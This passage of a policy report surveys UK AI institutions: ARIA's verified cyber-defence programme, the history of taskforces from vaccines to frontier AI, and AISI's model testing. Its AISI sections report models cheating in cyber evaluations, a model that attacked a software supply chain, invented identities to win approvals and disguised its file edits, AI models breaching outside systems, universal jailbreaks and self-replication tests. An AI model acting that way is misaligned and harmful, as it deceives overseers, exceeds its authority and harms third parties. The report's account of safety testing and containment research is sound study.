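ARIA then made a second cancellation, dropping plans for another call for gatekeepers in physical systems, such as grids and supply chains, in favour of cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's web page, explains that the original plan had allowed for the possibility that companies would not make the riskiest AI openly available, in which case a gatekeeper might have offered a safer way to use it. ARIA wrote that progress since then had falsified that hypothesis. Existing projects will run to their scheduled end, including one in which the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains and built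 models of how those chains work.

Dalrymple then became the programme's technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, its technical specialist since before the launch, replaced him as director. In the second programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann moved the £18 million into tools for writing and checking proofs because AI had progressed faster than expected and "timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely". The programme would therefore concentrate on making society more resilient.

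Ammann's first reason is better supported than her second. For the first, she cited measurements by METR and Epoch AI, two organisations that track what AI systems can do. For the second, she referred readers to the November interview, in which Dalrymple discussed the pace of AI and the danger of cyberattacks but not negotiations between governments. Her judgement may well be right, but governments could still agree on common principles for AI, as Burnham wants, without agreeing on gatekeepers.

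This was the more important of the two changes for policy. The first thesis amounted to a proposal that governments should allow powerful AI systems to act only through verified safeguards, though no government had adopted it. The second thesis offers tools that software developers can use whether or not governments act. This makes success more likely, but it gives up the part of the programme that would have needed a government rule.

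The programme's tools retain some of its earlier ambition. ARIA funds 22 theory projects, most of them at universities, to define a common mathematical language for models, specifications and proofs. Other teams are building databases in which many AI agents can work on proofs in parallel, and software that helps people audit the specifications. Another strand, for social scientists, concerns who should decide which risks are acceptable. Ammann admits that the programme depends on bets about how AI will develop, including whether frontier models will stay "reasonably steerable" until 2030.

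### The call for verified cyber defence

On 20 May 2026 ARIA offered £20 million to test whether AI can make proofs of security practical at scale. The call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), argues that attackers have the advantage today only because of how people write software. A defender has to close every gap, while an attacker needs to find only one. But if the defender can prove that a program always behaves as intended, an attacker has nothing to exploit in the program itself.

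The main obstacle to formal verification has been the labour it requires. Researchers needed about 27 person-years to verify the 9,300 lines of code in seL4, the core of an operating system. ARIA cites a recent benchmark of 12,504 specifications that tested whether commercially available language models could write programs with valid proofs. The models succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification, but on only 27% in Lean, a more demanding language. These results are encouraging, but the benchmark supplied the specifications, and writing them is often the hard part in real systems.

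The call therefore includes funding for people to attack the results. ARIA planned to fund three to six "blue teams", with about £2.5 million to £3.5 million each, and one independent "red team", with £2 million to £3 million. The teams work in eight-week cycles. A blue team builds and verifies a component for six weeks, the red team attacks it for one, and in the last week the teams review the findings and choose a harder target. Teams must publish their specifications and proofs so that outsiders can see exactly what they have proved. The work ends in November 2027.

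One of ARIA's suggested targets, a system that decides which devices on a private network may reach which others, addresses the weakness in the pump example. The network already authenticates its traffic, so a forged address achieves nothing, and the proof would have to show that a device loses its access when someone revokes it. Two other suggestions concern AI directly. In one, every output of an AI system, including any command it sends to other software, would have to pass through a series of checks. A proof would show that no output can bypass the checks, but not that the checks are effective. In the other, an AI agent could use only the files and tools for which it held an unforgeable permission, which would limit the damage it could do even under an attacker's control.

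These two targets descend most directly from the gatekeeper, and security breaches by AI models show their relevance. According to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, OpenAI admitted in 2026 that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and versions of Anthropic's Claude also breached outside systems. If Parliament ever requires developers to contain their agents, a regulator will need a way to tell whether the containment works.

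By October ARIA had funded eight projects, slightly more than it had planned, on subjects from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. By November it was accepting further proposals on a rolling basis, for review each quarter.

Meanwhile Google DeepMind, which has far more money than ARIA, had produced striking evidence for ARIA's hypothesis. On 10 November 2026 it presented proofs about the code behind Signal, an encrypted messaging app, according to Libnanews' *Signal*. Its AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on some 26,000 lines of specification and machine description that people still have to trust. The proofs take the basic cryptographic components as given and do not cover the whole app. When the researchers put two previously corrected flaws back into the code, it no longer satisfied the required properties. The project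 took four weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal's encryption*, though one of the researchers warned that there was "a long distance to go" before the method could cover all software.

This strengthens the technical case for the programme but makes it harder to justify, because ARIA says that it funds only what is unlikely to happen without it. A large laboratory may now do the parts of verified cyber defence that interest it without ARIA's support. ARIA has a stronger case for funding the less glamorous parts, namely independent testing of the defences by attacking them, open tools, and components for water companies and power networks that have no AI researchers.

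### Trust between agents, AI scientists and cheaper computing

ARIA's other AI programmes are further from regulation. Scaling Trust deals with AI agents that act for different people and have no reason to trust one another. Such agents would need to turn a person's vague wishes into precise security requirements, agree on terms and leave a record that others can audit, according to a summary by fundsforNGOs, a website that lists grants. ARIA's *Scaling Trust call for proposals* (2026), published in February, sought teams to build open-source tools and do fundamental research. A separate arena will let others attack the results. The audit records may eventually be useful for writing rules on liability for AI agents, but that is some way off.

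ARIA has also backed "AI scientists", systems meant to plan and carry out experiments with little human help.

Scaling Compute is Bramhavar's programme on cheaper hardware. According to ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2026), the agency awarded AI Sequrity £3.5 million and Callosum £2 million under the programme in March 2026, without a competition. Cheaper hardware could complicate regulation. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than a set amount of computation, and cheaper computation would let many more developers exceed that amount.

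This spending has brought ARIA's AI work most of its political attention. Amin and Wichers reported in *Dominic Cummings' "moonshot" agency awarded £52m to US tech firms* that ARIA had awarded nearly £9 million for energy-efficient AI to Rain Neuromorphics, an American company backed by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. They could not establish whether the firm was still trading. ARIA's records show that it paid the firm about £210,000 in January and February 2026. Chi Onwurah said it was unclear how such awards met the Act's aim of benefiting the UK. ARIA replied that over 80% of its funding goes to teams based in Britain, and that its contracts with foreign firms ensure that the benefits return to the UK.

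### Has any of this reached policy?

Direct evidence that ARIA's AI research has changed British policy is hard to find. Nobody appears to have counted how often white papers, Hansard or AISI's publications cite it, so some may do so. The government's AI white paper cannot contain such evidence because it came out in March 2023, almost a year before the first Safeguarded AI thesis, and the government has never introduced an AI bill that could be checked for ARIA's influence.

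The government's recent cyber plans are a fairer test, because they deal with the same subject as ARIA's call. On 12 October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced measures on AI and cybersecurity. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, he gave the job of responding to incidents with AI agents to AISI, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. ARIA was not among them. Narayan also suggested that Britain might develop new capabilities in "AI verification", which is close to ARIA's subject, but he presented this as an extension of AISI's expertise in testing.

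Ministers have also chosen different techniques from ARIA's. Officials have used frontier models to find and fix hundreds of flaws in government systems. Cyber Shield, a planned national defence system led at first by the NCSC and DSIT, would use AI agents to detect weaknesses and eventually repair them, according to CircleID's *UK Unveils AI Cyber Shield to Counter Machine-Speed Digital Threats*. ARIA hopes its call will help end this cycle of attack and repair. The ministers' choice is reasonable for now, since departments run a lot of old software that nobody is likely to prove correct soon. The amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that Narayan announced mainly covered identifying, reporting and reviewing serious AI incidents, rather than proving in advance that a system is safe.

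ARIA's research could more naturally contribute to policy through "safety cases", structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Dalrymple planned to help AISI analyse how these might work for systems with mathematical guarantees. Ammann imagines a regulator accepting a company's safety case because it contains a proof, but she points out that the regulator would need good reason to believe that the proof applied to the system actually in use. She is funding work on this, including ways to check a proof without seeing a company's secrets. However, no British law currently requires the developer of a frontier model to submit a safety case to anyone, so there is no procedure in which such a proof would count.

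Training researchers may matter more than any single technique. The 22 theory projects employ researchers who understand both AI and formal proof, and ARIA gave the American investment firm Pillar VC £10.9 million to run fellowships for AI researchers. Some of these people could later work for AISI or a regulator, though there are no public figures on how many have done so.

People at ARIA have also spoken to government before their research was finished. According to DigiconAsia, while Dalrymple was still programme director he publicly urged governments not to assume that advanced AI systems were reliable, and forecast that such systems might automate a full day's research work by late 2026. Clifford has influenced AI policy much more visibly, but as a government adviser rather than as ARIA's chair. When Gur gave the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee examples of research informing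 regulators, the best one came from neurotechnology.

ARIA's main hope of influence is therefore probably what Ammann calls "discursive impact", in which finished systems change what engineers and those who set standards believe is possible. She expects this to happen slowly, and American experience supports her view. About a decade ago, Kathleen Fisher's DARPA programme on hard-to-hack military systems showed that verified software could withstand determined attacks, even aboard a helicopter. Yet *DARPA convenes colloquium to advance rigorous cybersecurity techniques* (Daigle, 2025) reports that in June 2025 DARPA was still trying to persuade the defence industry to use such methods, and that Fisher, who called the technology "tried-and-true", was offering companies seed funding to try them. If ten years and the Pentagon's buying power did not make it standard, a British programme that ends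 in 2027 is unlikely to do so by example alone. Ministers could help without a new Act by requiring verified components in government contracts once ARIA's teams have some to sell.

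## What a taskforce is: from vaccines in 2020 to frontier AI in 2023

When British ministers set up an AI taskforce, they usually compare it to the Vaccine Taskforce, which bought the country's Covid-19 vaccines in 2020. Rishi Sunak's government made the comparison in April 2023, and Andy Burnham's did so again in July 2026. According to Computer Weekly, the Cabinet Office argued in 2026 that the Vaccine Taskforce had shown how much a unit can achieve if it has real authority and answers clearly to the Prime Minister.

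A taskforce of this kind is a temporary unit with a narrow goal, outside experts and a short reporting line to ministers. The Vaccine Taskforce had no legal powers of its own. It worked inside the business department of the time, which signed the contracts and answered to Parliament for the money. The taskforce at first lacked the licence it needed to buy vaccines. Public Health England already had one because it ran the country's other vaccination programmes, and it helped the taskforce get its own.

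### Vallance's part and Bingham's

Patrick Vallance, then the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, had the idea for the vaccine taskforce. In late March 2020 the chief executive of the BioIndustry Association, a trade body, asked him whether there could be a taskforce connected to central government, according to counsel at the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's hearing of *17 January 2025*. Vallance wanted a dedicated team, separate from the health department, to work on developing, buying and manufacturing vaccines. He chaired the taskforce's advisory board of academics and industry experts, and shared responsibility for its scientific and clinical leadership with Jonathan Van-Tam, the deputy chief medical officer.

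Kate Bingham, a venture capitalist who invests in new drugs, led the taskforce from 16 May until December 2020. She was already on Vallance's board when the health secretary, Matt Hancock, asked her on Boris Johnson's behalf to chair the taskforce full-time. In her witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), Bingham listed her conditions as a direct line to the Prime Minister, a dedicated budget, a six-month term and the right to approve all communications in advance. There was no open competition for the post, and Bingham had been at university with Johnson and was married to a Treasury minister, so critics could easily suspect favouritism. Officials did examine her investments closely, and one of her firm's funds stopped buying and selling vaccine shares until a year after she left.

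Bingham set the strategy and recruited people from industry. Her deputy, Clive Dix, a biotechnology executive, assembled the specialists who assessed the vaccines and recommended which to buy. Officials had already given that job to a management consultancy, but Bingham took it back because the firm had no specialist knowledge of vaccines. Nick Elliott, who had a military background, ran the Whitehall side as director general. Dix succeeded Bingham as chair and served until April 2021, as his statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry records, although the UK government's *A review of the Vaccine Taskforce* goes straight from Bingham to Dix's successor, Sir Richard Sykes.

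Vallance founded the Vaccines Taskforce and led its scientific advice, Bingham ran it while it chose and bought the vaccines, and the NHS carried out the vaccinations in England under a separate programme. Computer Weekly gave Vallance too much credit when he became chair of the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce in 2026, writing that he had "led the Vaccines Taskforce" and delivered the vaccination programme.

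The taskforce's line to the Prime Minister was also less direct than the Cabinet Office suggested. Bingham told the inquiry that she had little contact with Johnson, though he supported her strongly. She spoke most weekends to the business secretary, Alok Sharma, who was accountable to Parliament for the taskforce. Elliott, who was responsible for its performance, reported to the official in charge of the business department's spending. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into preparations for potential COVID-19 vaccines* (2020) found that the details of his responsibilities were not settled until November 2020, by which time the taskforce had done most of its buying. The line to Johnson probably helped mainly because other departments knew Bingham could take a dispute to him.

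### Speed, money and spread bets

The Treasury approved £5.2 billion for the Vaccine Taskforce in 2020 and raised this to £6.1 billion in the November Spending Review. By December the taskforce had about 200 staff, 80 of them from outside the civil service.

The taskforce could also spend money faster than an ordinary unit. The Treasury raised the amount that the business department could spend on one investment without Treasury approval from £70 million to £150 million. The Cabinet Office raised its own threshold for commercial deals from £10 million to £50 million. The business department's investment committee reached decisions in seven to nine days instead of the usual four weeks. A new panel of four ministers considered anything above £150 million, and by 8 December it had met six times and approved every vaccine contract.

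The taskforce's investments were scrutinised faster, but officials still had to write a full business case for each one. The higher Treasury limit came only in September, after the taskforce had reached five of its seven outline deals, so its early speed must have come from other things, such as ministers' attention and the experts' industry contacts.

The taskforce backed several vaccines instead of trying to guess which one would work. About 190 were in development around the world in April 2020. The taskforce ruled out any that could not start clinical trials that year, which left about 50, and then cut the list to 23 based on the likely immune response and whether the company could deliver. It investigated 12 of these in detail and reached deals for seven, of four different types.

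The taskforce's business case put the chance that any single vaccine would prove safe and effective at between 5% and 10%. If each vaccine has a probability p of success and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one of n vaccines works is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For seven vaccines, that is 30% if p is 5% and 52% if p is 10%. Independence is an optimistic assumption because a shared flaw could make several vaccines fail, which was a good reason to buy different types.

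The odds were far too pessimistic. By the end of 2022 the British regulator had approved all seven vaccines, and the government had cancelled or reduced some orders and donated millions of surplus doses.

The government also agreed to pay for vaccines before it knew whether they would work. By 8 December 2020 it had agreed to pay £914 million upfront in five contracts, only one of which provided for a full refund if the regulator rejected the vaccine. It also agreed to cover certain legal claims against the manufacturers, with no upper limit in four of the five contracts. Few departments would normally accept such terms, which would have looked reckless if the vaccines had failed.

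### What the taskforce delivered

Britain gave the first approved Covid-19 vaccine outside a trial on 8 December 2020. By the time the taskforce closed in September 2022, the country had used more than 150 million doses. The National Audit Office's *The rollout of the COVID-19 vaccination programme in England* (2022) cites an official estimate that vaccination had prevented up to 128,000 deaths and 262,000 hospital admissions by September 2021. Baroness Hallett's *Module 4 Chair's Statement*, which introduced the Covid inquiry's April 2026 report on vaccines and drugs, cites a study estimating that vaccines had saved almost 450,000 lives among people aged 25 or over in England by March 2023, and more than 25,000 in Scotland.

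These figures measure the effect of the vaccines, not of the taskforce. Without a taskforce, Britain would still have bought vaccines, though probably later, so the taskforce's contribution is the time it saved. Britain started vaccinating before any other European country, but its lead in buying may have been weeks rather than months. The government's review dates the British deal with Pfizer to 20 July 2020 and the European Union's to 11 November, which suggests a lead of almost four months. However, the British date is for an outline agreement, and the National Audit Office records that officials signed the contract in October.

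Hallett praised the taskforce's "excellent work" and wants future pandemic plans to include specialist taskforces. She also credited decades of earlier research, Britain's strength in clinical trials, the government's willingness to fund vaccines before knowing whether they would work, and a regulator that found quicker ways to authorise them. AI taskforces can't count on most of these advantages. Starmer (2026), then Prime Minister, told Parliament on the day her report came out that the government would respond to her recommendations in due course.

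The taskforce did less well in its longer-term aim of building up British manufacturing. The government put £93 million and then another £48 million into a vaccine factory in Oxfordshire, but did not need it during the pandemic because other sites produced enough. In 2022 the factory's board decided to sell it to an American company. There was also a taskforce for drugs to treat Covid-19. In a closing argument at the UK Covid-19 Inquiry on 31 January 2025, one party argued that this work had been slower and more bureaucratic than the work on vaccines, with more limited results. This was not a finding, but it is a reason to doubt that the taskforce format explains the success with vaccines.

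### From foundation models to frontier AI

In April 2023 Sunak's government announced an initial £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. Foundation models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are AI systems that learn from huge amounts of data and can do many different tasks. According to TechStory, the new unit would follow the example of the Vaccine Taskforce and report directly to the Prime Minister and the technology secretary. It would spend its money on infrastructure for foundation models and on buying AI for public services, with the first pilots due within six months. It would also build Britain's own capabilities and promote AI safety internationally.

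The AI taskforce already had a looser design than the Vaccine Taskforce. The Vaccine Taskforce had three formal objectives, but its early work focused mainly on the first, getting vaccines for Britain. The AI taskforce had to help public services, British industry and global safety at the same time, with about a fiftieth of the vaccine budget.

Matt Clifford, the chair of ARIA, advised on the new taskforce until Sunak appointed Ian Hogarth as its chair in June 2023. Hogarth was a technology investor and a co-author of the annual *State of AI Report*. Two months earlier he had argued in the Financial Times for slowing the race to build AI more capable than people. Like Bingham, he had invested in the industry he would be dealing with, and he agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models.

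Under Hogarth, the taskforce focused on safety. Its first progress report, in September, announced a new name, the Frontier AI Taskforce, and an advisory board that included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the head of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. Hogarth wrote that the department employed only one full-time frontier AI researcher when he arrived. He recruited academics and people from AI companies, and the taskforce began working with specialist testing organisations, including ARC Evals, now called METR.

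In its second report, at the end of October, the taskforce said its research team had about 150 years of combined experience, three times as much as before. This was an achievement for a government that had started with almost nobody, but the figure measures only what went into the taskforce, whereas the Vaccine Taskforce could also report signed contracts and doses on order.

Sunak hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI, and researchers from the taskforce demonstrated some of those risks to the delegates. Leading developers also agreed to work with governments on testing models before and after release, though the agreement was not legally binding.

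During the summit Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, a permanent body that Hogarth continued to chair. The institute took on the part of the original mission that was least like buying vaccines. The two parts most like it, finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening British capabilities, stayed with the technology department as ordinary policy work.

### Where the comparison holds

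The vaccine model depended on several conditions that ministers rarely mention when they cite it, including a goal that everybody could measure. A regulator independent of the taskforce decided whether each vaccine was safe and effective, and anyone could count the doses. AI safety has no comparably measurable goal. Hogarth's team could count the models it tested, but could not tell from that number how safe they were.

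AI adoption can meet this condition if ministers choose a specific goal, such as halving the time doctors spend writing up notes. It does not meet it when the goal is as broad as transforming public services and driving growth, which Tech.eu's *UK government AI Taskforce chaired by Lord Vallance launches* (2026) lists among the aims of Burnham's new unit.

The Vaccine Taskforce also had a product to buy. The same approach suits AI adoption, since a hospital can buy software much as the state bought vaccines. It doesn't suit AI safety as well, because although a government can pay for computers, researchers and outside testers, it mainly wants private companies to build their models safely and hold back dangerous ones, which requires either the companies' agreement or a law.

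Vaccine suppliers wanted the British government as a customer in 2020 because it offered cash in advance, protection from some lawsuits and a good place to run trials, and they stood to make a lot of money. Even so, a few companies ignored the taskforce's requests for data. AI companies are similarly keen to sell to the public sector, which may be a problem because a department that depends on their advice could buy more than it needs.

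The incentives are much weaker in safety testing. A developer gets free expert scrutiny and some goodwill, but risks a finding that delays a profitable release. In June 2023 Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic promised the British government early or priority access to their models for safety research. The promise committed them to little, because ministers had no purchase order to cancel if a company later changed its mind.

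The remaining condition was an end date. It was less firm than the word "taskforce" suggests, but Bingham had a six-month term and the Treasury approved money only for work up to 2022–23. When the taskforce closed, the UK Health Security Agency took over vaccine supply as a permanent function. A project to introduce one AI tool in one service could also have an end date, but safety testing has to continue as long as companies keep releasing more capable models. Sunak was therefore right to make the AI taskforce permanent, although this meant giving up the end date, the most distinctive feature of the model he had started from.

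Applying the taskforce's spread of bets to safety has a deeper problem. The taskforce needed only one of its seven vaccines to work, so adding another always improved its chances. A department trying out several AI tools can likewise keep the best and drop the rest. With dangerous AI, however, a single failure may be enough to cause the harm. If seven vaccines each have a 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 30%. By the same calculation, seven AI models that each have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe have a 30% chance of causing at least one. The 5% for AI is only an illustration, but each additional untested frontier model would raise the risk.

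The recruitment method did transfer well. Bingham complained that the civil service was generally suspicious of industry and had not kept up relationships with vaccine companies, so she recruited people who knew the field personally. Hogarth did the same for AI, and his access to the Prime Minister and the urgency of the summit probably made it easier to attract researchers who could earn far more elsewhere. The ability to recruit experts is a sound reason for setting up an AI taskforce, but a vaccine taskforce could turn expertise directly into contracts, while an AI safety taskforce has to persuade others to act on its findings.

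### A taskforce for the armed forces

The Ministry of Defence has since set up a unit that is closer to the vaccine model. It announced the Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce on 10 June 2026, according to UKPOL (2026), a website that reposts political press releases. The unit is meant to get AI tools to soldiers, sailors and aircrew faster, and its first tasks include adding AI to military planning and building systems that process intelligence quickly enough to help commanders make decisions.

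The government can buy these things from companies that want to sell them. The first partners include Rowden, a British engineering company, and the taskforce intends to make it easier for small firms to win defence work. The ministry has an advantage that Bingham lacked. She had to compete with every other government for scarce doses, but a British company that makes AI for military planning has few customers at home apart from the armed forces.

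The other conditions are less clearly in place. The UK government's *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline* gives no budget, numerical target or end date. Sir Richard Knighton, the Chief of the Defence Staff, promised that the taskforce would not be "just another piece of window dressing". But outsiders will not be able to tell whether it has sped up the delivery of new tools unless the ministry publishes how long delivery takes now.

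The taskforce also has exemptions from standard financial and procedural controls, though the announcement does not list them or identify who approves large purchases instead. In 2020 auditors could list each spending limit that the Treasury and Cabinet Office had raised, and ministers still approved every vaccine contract. Military secrecy will make similar scrutiny of this taskforce harder. It must follow the ministry's existing oversight rules, and a new advisory group will include ethics experts, but those experts are unlikely to notice a bad contract.

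Although Starmer launched the taskforce, it reports to Knighton rather than to the Prime Minister. This gives it less political weight than Bingham had, but may make it less vulnerable to a change of Prime Minister, which happened the month after the launch.

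## A testing institute without legal powers: AISI

The Frontier AI Taskforce became a permanent body in November 2023, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI). Its staff test the most capable AI models, often before their public release, and report their findings to companies and ministers. They probably know more about these models than anyone else in the British state, but they cannot legally require a company to give them access to one.

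AISI is a unit of a government department with no separate legal identity, so its agreements with AI companies are agreements with the government. No Act sets out its duties or guarantees its existence. Ministers can change its remit, leadership or budget for any lawful reason, whereas they can give ARIA orders only on grounds of national security. AISI's transfer to the Cabinet Office in July 2026 needed little formality. When its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell (2026), published their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* on 30 November, the website's footer still listed the institute under the abolished DSIT.

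No Act requires AISI to report to Parliament. In July 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which was collecting evidence on AI and the workforce, asked to meet the institute. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, complained in a letter, *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026), that AISI had left the request unconfirmed until September and then offered a date in the party conference recess, when MPs would be away.

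### Money and staff

According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the government has backed AISI with £360 million, while AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), will receive about $10 million this year. The £360 million must cover several years. Reporter.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek news article, puts AISI's annual budget at about £66 million, after an allocation of £240 million in 2025. At the exchange rate The Star used, £66 million is about $88 million, almost nine times what CAISI will receive.

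Published counts of AISI's staff differ. The Star reported roughly 100 employees in May 2026, while other counts put the number near 250. The most likely explanation is that the lower figure covers only researchers and engineers, and the higher one includes staff who run grants, security, operations and relations with other governments. AISI has counted its technical staff separately before. It reported over 30 technical researchers in May 2024, so about 100 two years later is plausible. The figure of 250 is less well documented.

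### How an evaluation works

AISI's evaluations depend on agreements with developers. It has had arrangements with OpenAI and Anthropic for some years. According to its blog, it also signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and began a collaboration with Microsoft in May 2026. The companies enter these agreements voluntarily and decide which models to offer.

AISI's access to models can go well beyond what a paying customer gets. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, a law firm's summary, describes how Anthropic and OpenAI gave government testers "deep system access" in 2025. Testers often examine a version of the model without many of its usual restrictions, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*. A model that refuses to write malicious code may still be able to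 write it, and someone may later find a way round the refusal, so AISI wants to know the model's abilities as well as its usual behaviour.

The tests range from written questions to long practical exercises. In biology and chemistry, AISI compares models' answers with those of PhD holders. In computer security, it gives models "capture the flag" puzzles, in which a model proves it has broken into a system by finding a short piece of hidden text. It also builds "cyber ranges", networks of computers that imitate a real target, for models to attack in several steps. Other researchers try to defeat the model's safeguards, and some studies measure how much a model helps ordinary people with a difficult task.

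A low score can understate a model's ability, because testers may not have got the best out of it. After AISI spent two weeks improving the software that lets one model use tools and plan its work, the model's score on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. In 2026 AISI also reported that raising the limit on computing power changed how capable models appeared. Models can also cheat, and in July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

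After testing a model, AISI gives its findings to the developer, who can strengthen the safeguards before release. AISI cannot approve or ban the model. In chemistry and biology, it also assesses models against the companies' own risk thresholds, which the companies can change.

AISI also briefs ministers and officials, since its purpose is to improve their understanding of AI's risks. It then decides what to publish. It sometimes names a model and publishes within days, and sometimes combines results from many models without naming any. It withholds details of its most dangerous tasks but gives away Inspect, its testing software. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* credits Inspect with opening AISI's methods to governments and researchers elsewhere.

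AISI's testing can be dangerous. In August 2026 it disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation. Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on. Eastern Eye reported that the model invented identities to persuade people to approve its actions, and rewrote files to look harmless, before researchers stopped it after about an hour. AISI published its own account and had tightened its security by October, though it said work remained.

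### The new name in February 2025

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, changed "Safety" in the institute's name to "Security" in a speech at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would work with the Home Office on criminal misuse, including ways to stop people from making abuse images with AI.

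Kyle also said that "the work of the AI Security Institute won't change", which was largely accurate. AISI has continued to study subjects that have little to do with crime or national defence, including whether chatbots misinform voters, how persuasive they are, how readily they flatter users and whether they make office workers more productive. It also still studies how people might lose control of advanced AI. The clearest change is that its remit no longer covers bias, meaning whether a model treats some groups of people unfairly, for example when a company uses it to screen job applicants. Existing regulators now have to examine this without AISI's help.

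Critics of the change also worried about secrecy. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the defence think tank RUSI, gives the institute's move from safety to security as an example of "securitisation", in which governments treat a subject as an urgent threat, and fewer people make the decisions and disclose less about them. AISI has published a great deal since 2025, so the new name did not make it secretive. But a minister redefined its purpose in a speech, without a vote or a consultation, and a later minister could narrow it further in the same way.

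### Evidence without advice: the Frontier AI Trends Report

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published on 18 December 2025, brought together two years of tests on more than 30 systems. In the accompanying UK government press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, ministers said the report was "not intended to make policy recommendations". It was also not a forecast or an assessment of the risks that AI poses in real-world use.

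AISI's best-known findings concern computer security. It sorted its tasks by the experience a person would need and normally gave each model ten attempts at each. On apprentice-level tasks, for people with less than a year's experience, the best models succeeded less than 9% of the time in late 2023 and about 50% in 2025. In 2025 a model also completed an expert-level task for the first time. AISI defined expert-level tasks as typically requiring more than ten years' experience, though the press release gave the figure as "up to 10 years".

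AISI then asked experts how long each cyber task would take a person, and estimated the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. That length rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour in mid-2025, doubling roughly every eight months. AISI described eight months as an upper bound, and by May 2026 it reported that the doubling had sped up and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends.

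AISI measured how much AI helps non-experts in biology by asking them to write a laboratory plan for recovering a virus, some with a frontier model and others with only the internet. Those with the model had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible plan, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 7.9. This is a ratio of odds, not probabilities, so if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 54% of the AI group would have. AISI assesses plans like these on a ten-point scale, where a score below five means that an essential component is missing, and it tested some in a real laboratory to check the scale. Carrying out a feasible plan is much harder than writing one, although AISI also reported that novices with access to a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks.

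AISI tested safeguards by looking for a "universal jailbreak", a single method that gets a model to answer many kinds of forbidden request. For one system, its experts needed ten minutes and a publicly known weakness to get answers about biological misuse. For another, released six months later, they needed more than seven hours and a new method. These times compare only two leading systems in one heavily defended subject, so the press release read too much into them when it reported "a roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations. Progress elsewhere was much more limited, and AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. It concluded that a system's resistance depended mostly on how much effort the company had put into its defences, and hardly at all on how capable the model was.

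The last set of tests concerned self-replication, a model's ability to copy itself onto new computers. AISI used 11 simplified tasks, such as buying computing power from a cloud provider and passing the identity checks that financial services require. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models did better at obtaining money and computers than at copying themselves and staying in place afterwards. AISI saw no sign that any model would try to replicate spontaneously.

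Ministers could draw different conclusions from these figures. One could take the seven-hour jailbreak as evidence that companies are fixing the problem without a law. Another could point out that AISI broke into every system and conclude that the law should set a minimum standard. To choose between them, a government has to judge how much harm a successful attack would cause, how much a rule would cost and who should bear the remaining risk. AISI's tests help only with the first judgement, and do not settle it.

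The roles of providing evidence and giving advice were never fully separate. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer when the report came out, was also the Prime Minister's AI adviser. AISI has since moved closer to giving advice under its own name. In October 2026 it published its view of the technical practices that AI companies most urgently need, and the directors' letter to Burnham followed in November.

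### How American models left and returned in 2026

AISI's access reached its high point in April 2026, when it tested Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. According to The Star, AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing. Six days after Anthropic announced the model, AISI published its findings, which reported a significant improvement in multi-step attacks. In the Trends Report four months earlier, models had mostly failed to get past the easiest of the first three stages in one of AISI's cyber ranges. ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) quotes Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, saying that many other countries wanted to learn from AISI's work.

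Meanwhile, the American government was taking more control over who could use such models. On 12 June the US Department of Commerce required a licence to distribute Mythos 5 and another Anthropic model, Fable 5, under a 2018 export control law. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), a letter from a Democratic congressman to the Commerce Secretary, called this a significant new use of those powers. In July a South Korean official told MLex, a regulatory news service, that American influence over model releases had caused unease among the leading national AI safety institutes.

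On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a limited group of approved partners, but had not given it to AISI. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relayed the Financial Times' account that comparable American organisations had received the model, and that British officials feared a wider turn to protectionism among American AI companies. De Zoete confirmed in a letter to Byrne's committee that AISI had not had access. He wrote that Anthropic had made clear at the time that no organisation outside the US had the model, so AISI had not been singled out.

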